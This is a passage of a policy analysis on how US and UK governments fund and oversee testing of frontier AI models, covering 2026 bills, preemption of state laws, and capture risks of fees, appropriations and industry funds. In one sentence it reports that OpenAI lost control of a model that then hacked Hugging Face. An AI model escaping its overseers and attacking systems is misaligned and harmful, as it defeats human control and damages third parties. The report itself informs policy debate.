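By 2026 California, New York and Illinois had passed laws requiring safety disclosures from frontier developers. OpenAI wants Congress to write the elements these laws share into federal law and then preempt state laws on the same risks, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". In 2025 it offered voluntary cooperation in return for protection from state laws, but it now accepts mandatory evaluations, audits and incident reports, with penalties for breaking the rules.

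In its June framework, Anthropic opposed federal preemption of state law unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposals. Even then, states would keep their authority outside the specific functions the federal law covered, and companies that complied with federal rules could still be liable under state law.

The draft bill was hard to reconcile with that position. According to Hashim, it would have preempted the three states' frontier AI laws and prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department would have had no authority to strengthen the federal rules later. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

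Google's June paper is milder than its 2025 submission. It says that the federal government should ultimately lead on national security and that Google has supported some state initiatives.

### The bills of 2026 and their price tags

Legislators proposed the sums under discussion in Congress. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office shows that it would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, more than the $84 million that IFP considers necessary. CAISI could also charge fees to large frontier developers and to the private organizations it licensed to audit them. For three years, the draft would preempt state laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models.

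The much cheaper AI Security and Innovation Act would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, less than the $27 million the administration requested for 2027. It would also rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Obernolte introduced the bill on 18 June with four cosponsors, and the House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 a week later.

Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, according to Roll Call. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favored more money but did not want the amount to endanger the bill's progress. Obernolte withdrew the amendment and said nobody yet knew exactly how much CAISI needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the cap on specialist hires. The committee did add work for the center, including standards for AI agents, research on interpreting how models work, and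 monitoring of AI systems that do AI research.

Obernolte returned to the subject at a hearing in July. That week OpenAI had disclosed that it had lost control of a model, which then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Obernolte said the incident showed the urgency of CAISI's mission, FedScoop reported.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called many provisions of the Obernolte–Trahan draft "thoughtful and worthy of support" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). He also said that federal testing should strengthen CAISI, but he did not mention the $100 million or the fees. Anthropic and Google did not endorse a figure for CAISI in their June plans either.

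Lehane also described national legislation as part of a larger international project. He cited Altman's proposal for a US-led forum that would set standards and provide "expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks", and praised a new paper by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as another contribution to that discussion.

In July Obernolte and Trahan turned the Commerce Department parts of their draft into the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption and stricter auditing. *What They're Saying*, from Trahan's office, collects ten statements on the bill from policy groups and researchers. None is from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, but a company's absence from a sponsor's list of praise doesn't mean it opposed the bill.

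According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), none of the AI bills that House committees approved that summer had reached the House floor by 17 September. These included the AI Security and Innovation Act, even though it had passed committee unanimously.

In the autumn, legislators proposed stronger government powers over AI. On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which no longer has Obernolte as a formal sponsor, contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before an advanced model is released, the kind of rule that Altman had called disastrous in 2025. Both bills would rely on private verification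 organizations. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies and let CAISI limit how fast their models' capabilities grow.

None of the three bills would preempt stronger state laws, so OpenAI would have to accept new federal duties without the single national standard it wants. None had become law by early December, and any still pending when the new Congress convenes in January 2027 will expire. The White House has moved faster on private oversight. Hashim and colleagues report that it gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

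## Who should pay: the objection that taxpayers carry the companies' safety costs

The objection to public funding rests on a common rule about dangerous products, that whoever creates a risk and profits from it should pay to find out how serious it is. Under this rule, testing is a cost of making an AI model, like electricity or engineers' salaries, and taxpayers who cover it are subsidizing the companies. Drug makers already follow this rule. They have to run clinical trials under a framework that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) established, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, which calls for similar independent checks on AI. Anthropic accepts much the same rule for its data centers' effect on electricity prices.

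Critics tend to mix this objection with two others: that companies support a voluntary institute to avoid binding duties, and that government tests give the companies' products credibility for free. Each objection depends on different evidence.

### Whether public money replaces company spending

Few people have published the cost objection in full. Fatima Faisal Khan comes closest in a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology on OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint. OpenAI's definition of safety covers catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, but leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and other areas where companies face regular compliance costs. Khan considers the narrow definition defensible but convenient, because it "routes the burden to government and away from frontier model producers".

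Khan does not claim that OpenAI would test less if CAISI tested more, and no published study appears to examine whether public funding displaces company spending on AI safety. Such a study would have to compare a company's spending on testing before and after a government institute began examining its models, while accounting for the rapid growth of the company's other budgets. Companies do not routinely publish the necessary figures.

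The indirect evidence is mixed. An article in Lawfare argues that frontier AI companies underinvest in safety because they are racing each other, regulation lags behind the technology, and no company could pay for a true catastrophe, so each leaves part of the risk out of its calculations. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* also warns that companies in a hurry can do too little to protect against real dangers. If these accounts are right, closing CAISI would not lead the companies to spend more to make up for it, because the same pressures would remain. In Britain, AI companies have put money into government safety research despite a much larger public budget. That is evidence against the idea that public funding simply replaces company spending, although the companies may have taken the money from research they would otherwise have funded themselves.

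Companies could not take over some of the testing even if they paid for it. Evaluators need classified weapons data to find out whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon. They may also need the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, on computers that can withstand attack by a foreign state. The Federation of American Scientists' 2025 policy memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a dedicated facility for this work. Khan agrees that the government has unique assets, but adds that it still lacks many of the clearances and information-sharing arrangements needed to use them. CAISI's agreements allow classified testing, so the problem is probably one of scale.

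The government has to run these tests because of secrecy, but that does not mean taxpayers have to pay for them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission carries out its own safety reviews and bills the companies it licenses.

A similar limit applies to the argument that test methods are a public good, meaning that many people can use them at once and it is hard to exclude non-payers. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), an Oxford paper, applies the concept to AI safety internationally. If one developer paid for a reliable test of biological weapons risk and published it, its competitors could use the test for free, so each developer has a reason to wait for another to act. Some methods fit the definition poorly because evaluators have to keep them secret so that developers cannot train their models on the test questions. For the rest, the argument shows that somebody has to organize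 collective funding, but a compulsory levy on developers would do that just as well as general taxation.

The companies already contribute by giving CAISI access to their models, and their engineers presumably spend time preparing them. Nobody has published an estimate of what this is worth. The contribution is partly self-interested, because, as another Lawfare article points out, the leading developers want to avoid the headlines that a dangerous release would bring.

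### Whether a voluntary institute replaces binding duties

*Safety first?*, published in May 2024 by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, argued against voluntary testing. It reported that three of the four major developers had failed to give the UK's AI safety institute the access it requested to their latest models before release. The paper called for the safety institute to have legal power to demand access and block unsafe models, and considered testing without such powers meaningless. It criticized the government's approach but did not accuse the companies of supporting the safety institute to escape regulation.

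The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses that kind of exchange more directly in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. OpenAI offers to accept federal duties in return for preemption of state laws. Mowshowitz worries that Congress would water down those duties, that the administration would enforce them selectively or not at all, and that Congress might never return to the subject after states had lost the power to act. He also observes that a mandatory evaluation with a deadline and no power to block release "actively helps frontier labs". Even so, he welcomes the blueprint as a serious starting point and thinks it could become a deal worth accepting if the details are good.

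Khan warns that Congress can displace state laws on the day a bill takes effect, but CAISI would need years to develop the evaluation methods meant to replace them. California's law is already in force, so the country could lose working rules and have no usable replacement for some time. Khan also suggests that when CAISI misses a deadline, the law could give it a limited extension instead of letting the developer release its model automatically.

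The companies' record only partly supports the complaint. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but Amodei called for mandatory testing in 2023, and all three companies proposed compulsory checks in 2026. Funding an institute does not prevent Congress from passing binding rules. The risk that funding will replace such rules comes from preemption, which would remove existing duties.

### Whether a government test lends companies credibility

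Anthropic in 2023 and the signatories of the July 2024 letter promoted independent testing partly for its commercial value. A company that benefits commercially from a government test receives something like a certification without paying for the test.

Khan's version of the complaint is about who writes the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop methods with the developers and to use measurements they supply. Khan argues that if the companies effectively set the standard, CAISI would give industry preferences the government's authority, which would be worse than having a more modest institute. Khan accepts that CAISI needs the companies' expertise, but wants the institute to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final decision on what they contain.

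Even an honestly conducted test can mislead buyers. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that small changes to a product can override its safety features, so a test of one version may reveal little about the version people use months later. Examiners may also be too friendly with the companies they test. When CAISI announced new testing agreements in May 2026, its director, Chris Fall, called them "expanded industry collaborations", Axios reported.

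Asking each company to pay its own examiner would make this problem worse. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, overlooked signs of fraud while earning millions in consulting fees from the company. Many AI assessment organizations are small, so losing a single client could threaten their survival. A tester can add credibility only if it is financially secure enough to report bad results, and public funding helps with that. CAISI can currently add little credibility, because in June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments.

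### What the cost would mean for a developer

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $7.7 million an hour, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At that rate, CAISI's $10 million appropriation equals about 80 minutes of revenue, and the $100 million budget in the Obernolte–Trahan draft equals about 13 hours.

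Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. If they divided $100 million equally, each would pay $20 million a year. Anthropic takes in that much revenue in less than three hours. It had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, but a quarterly payment of $5 million would have increased the loss by less than 1 percent.

The companies could therefore pay for CAISI, even at ten times its current appropriation, but that does not establish that they should, because the argument for charging them depends on who creates the risk rather than on their wealth. The alleged subsidy also looks small. Divided among five developers, the current appropriation is worth $2 million to each, and only if the developer would otherwise have bought the same testing.

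Taxpayers could face a much larger cost if a model causes a catastrophe that its developer cannot pay for. The *Lawfare* article on underinvestment proposes making frontier companies jointly liable for damages beyond what the responsible company can afford, as American insurers are when one of them fails. Joint liability would give each company a financial reason to care about its competitors' safety, and it would shift far more of the potential cost from taxpayers to the industry than a testing fee would.

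### Ways to pay and the risk of capture

| Way to pay | Examples | Recent figures | Main risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | CAISI | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2026 | Lobbying, and staff who come from the companies |
| User fees | FDA, Nuclear Regulatory Commission | About $4.7 million for a full new drug application in fiscal 2026 | Bargaining over fees and the speed of reviews |
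| Industry-funded body | Financial Industry Regulatory Authority; Google's proposed FARO | $10 million to $50 million per company in one proposal for AI | Industry influence over the budget and board |
| Joint funding | UK Alignment Project | £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI | Donors' influence over what the money supports |

An annual appropriation means the examiner takes no money from the companies, but it leaves the examiner dependent on Congress and the administration. It could also become expensive. According to the Federation of American Scientists memo, an enlarged CAISI would cost an estimated $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year after that, an annual range that includes IFP's $84 million.

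Companies can capture an office without paying for it. In October 2024, the companies asked Congress to authorize the US AI Safety Institute. Paul Winfree, a former White House budget official, called the request "classic regulatory capture" in National Review's *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* (2024) and said it would help large companies stifle competition. He also objected to how the government was funding the institute, including its use of money meant for technology upgrades. Parts of the article are wrong. Congress had already provided up to $10 million for the institute, and neither of the bills the companies supported would have let it regulate anyone.

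Staffing is a more plausible route. Hardly anyone outside the frontier companies knows how to evaluate their models, so Khan thinks a revolving door is almost unavoidable. She recommends recusal rules and a waiting period before staff can move between CAISI and the companies, but OpenAI's blueprint includes neither.

The grants an institute awards also need oversight. On 14 December 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee and its subcommittees wrote to NIST's director about the new institute's plans to fund outside research. They were concerned that NIST had not explained how it would choose recipients, and urged it to hold AI safety research to ordinary scientific standards. Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023) lists three Democrats and three Republicans as signatories. One of them, Jay Obernolte,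 later sponsored bills to authorize the institute, so the letter did not reflect general hostility to it.

User fees address the cost objection most directly, because the government does the work and the companies pay for it. Fees provide nearly half of the FDA's budget. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must recover almost all of its budget through fees, apart from activities that Congress has excluded. The Ada Lovelace Institute expects effective AI regulation may need similar fees or levies, since established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would also have let CAISI charge large developers.

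When the law fixes a fee, a company cannot withhold it to punish an unwelcome result, but the payers can still gain influence. Before Congress renews the FDA's fee program every five years, the agency negotiates the terms with drug companies, including targets for how quickly it will review applications. With only about five AI developers paying, each would have a strong voice in such talks. A flat fee could also discourage new competitors. Khan compares evaluation requirements to a tollbooth for startups entering the frontier market, and notes that OpenAI does not specify who would pay for compliance.

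An industry-funded body such as Google's proposed FARO would spare taxpayers most of the cost but give the companies more influence. In *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, Gondwe (2026) points out that the companies would also supply much of the FARO's expertise and sit on its board. Google wants the body to consider speed to market, which could make it harder to delay a model when the evidence is incomplete. Gondwe would accept such a body only with safeguards, including a public-interest majority on the board and legally required funding administered by an independent party.

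Koivula and Tlaie propose a simpler arrangement in which companies pay into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit. The fund would choose, pay and regularly rotate the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million at 2025 levels, so one large developer's share could exceed CAISI's whole appropriation.

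Much of the legislation under discussion has a weaker design. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed private verifiers. The Institute for Law & AI objects in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that developers would typically select and pay the organizations that certify them. The institute would prefer to make developers buy liability insurance, so that insurers would lose their own money if they misjudged a risk.

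Americans for Responsible Innovation, which helped organize the 2024 letters asking for public money, now proposes combining public and private funding. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its proposal, calls for government examiners with dedicated funding to inspect every covered developer from the start. Private verifiers could help later, if a reliable market for them develops. Developers would pay for the verifiers through a fund that the regulator controls, and the law would cap the share of a verifier's revenue that could come from any one developer. This answers much of the cost objection, although taxpayers would probably still pay for the government's own inspections.

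Britain has gone furthest with joint funding. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, which pays for research on making AI systems follow human intentions and remain under human control. It began with more than £15 million and backers including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total at £27 million after OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth, but the announcement does not give amounts for Anthropic, Amazon or Microsoft. The project offers researchers up to £1 million each and drew more than 800 applicants in its first round.

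Most of these grants have little to do with judging a company's product, so donors have less chance to buy a lenient result. Donors could still steer research toward questions that suit them, much as Tsalidis and Klein feared with the foundation in the 2024 Senate bill. The Federation of American Scientists memo nevertheless suggests a NIST foundation as a backup if Congress provides too little money.

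In October 2026 the British government announced a larger partnership, the AI Biosecurity Lab, to detect disease outbreaks and develop vaccines and treatments with AI. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the government is providing £100 million. OpenAI has committed £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, and they encourage the lab to build its work around the donors' models.

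The British government has kept testing separate from these arrangements. In the same week, it promised the UK AI Security Institute another £120 million of public money (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026) and announced no company contribution toward that sum.
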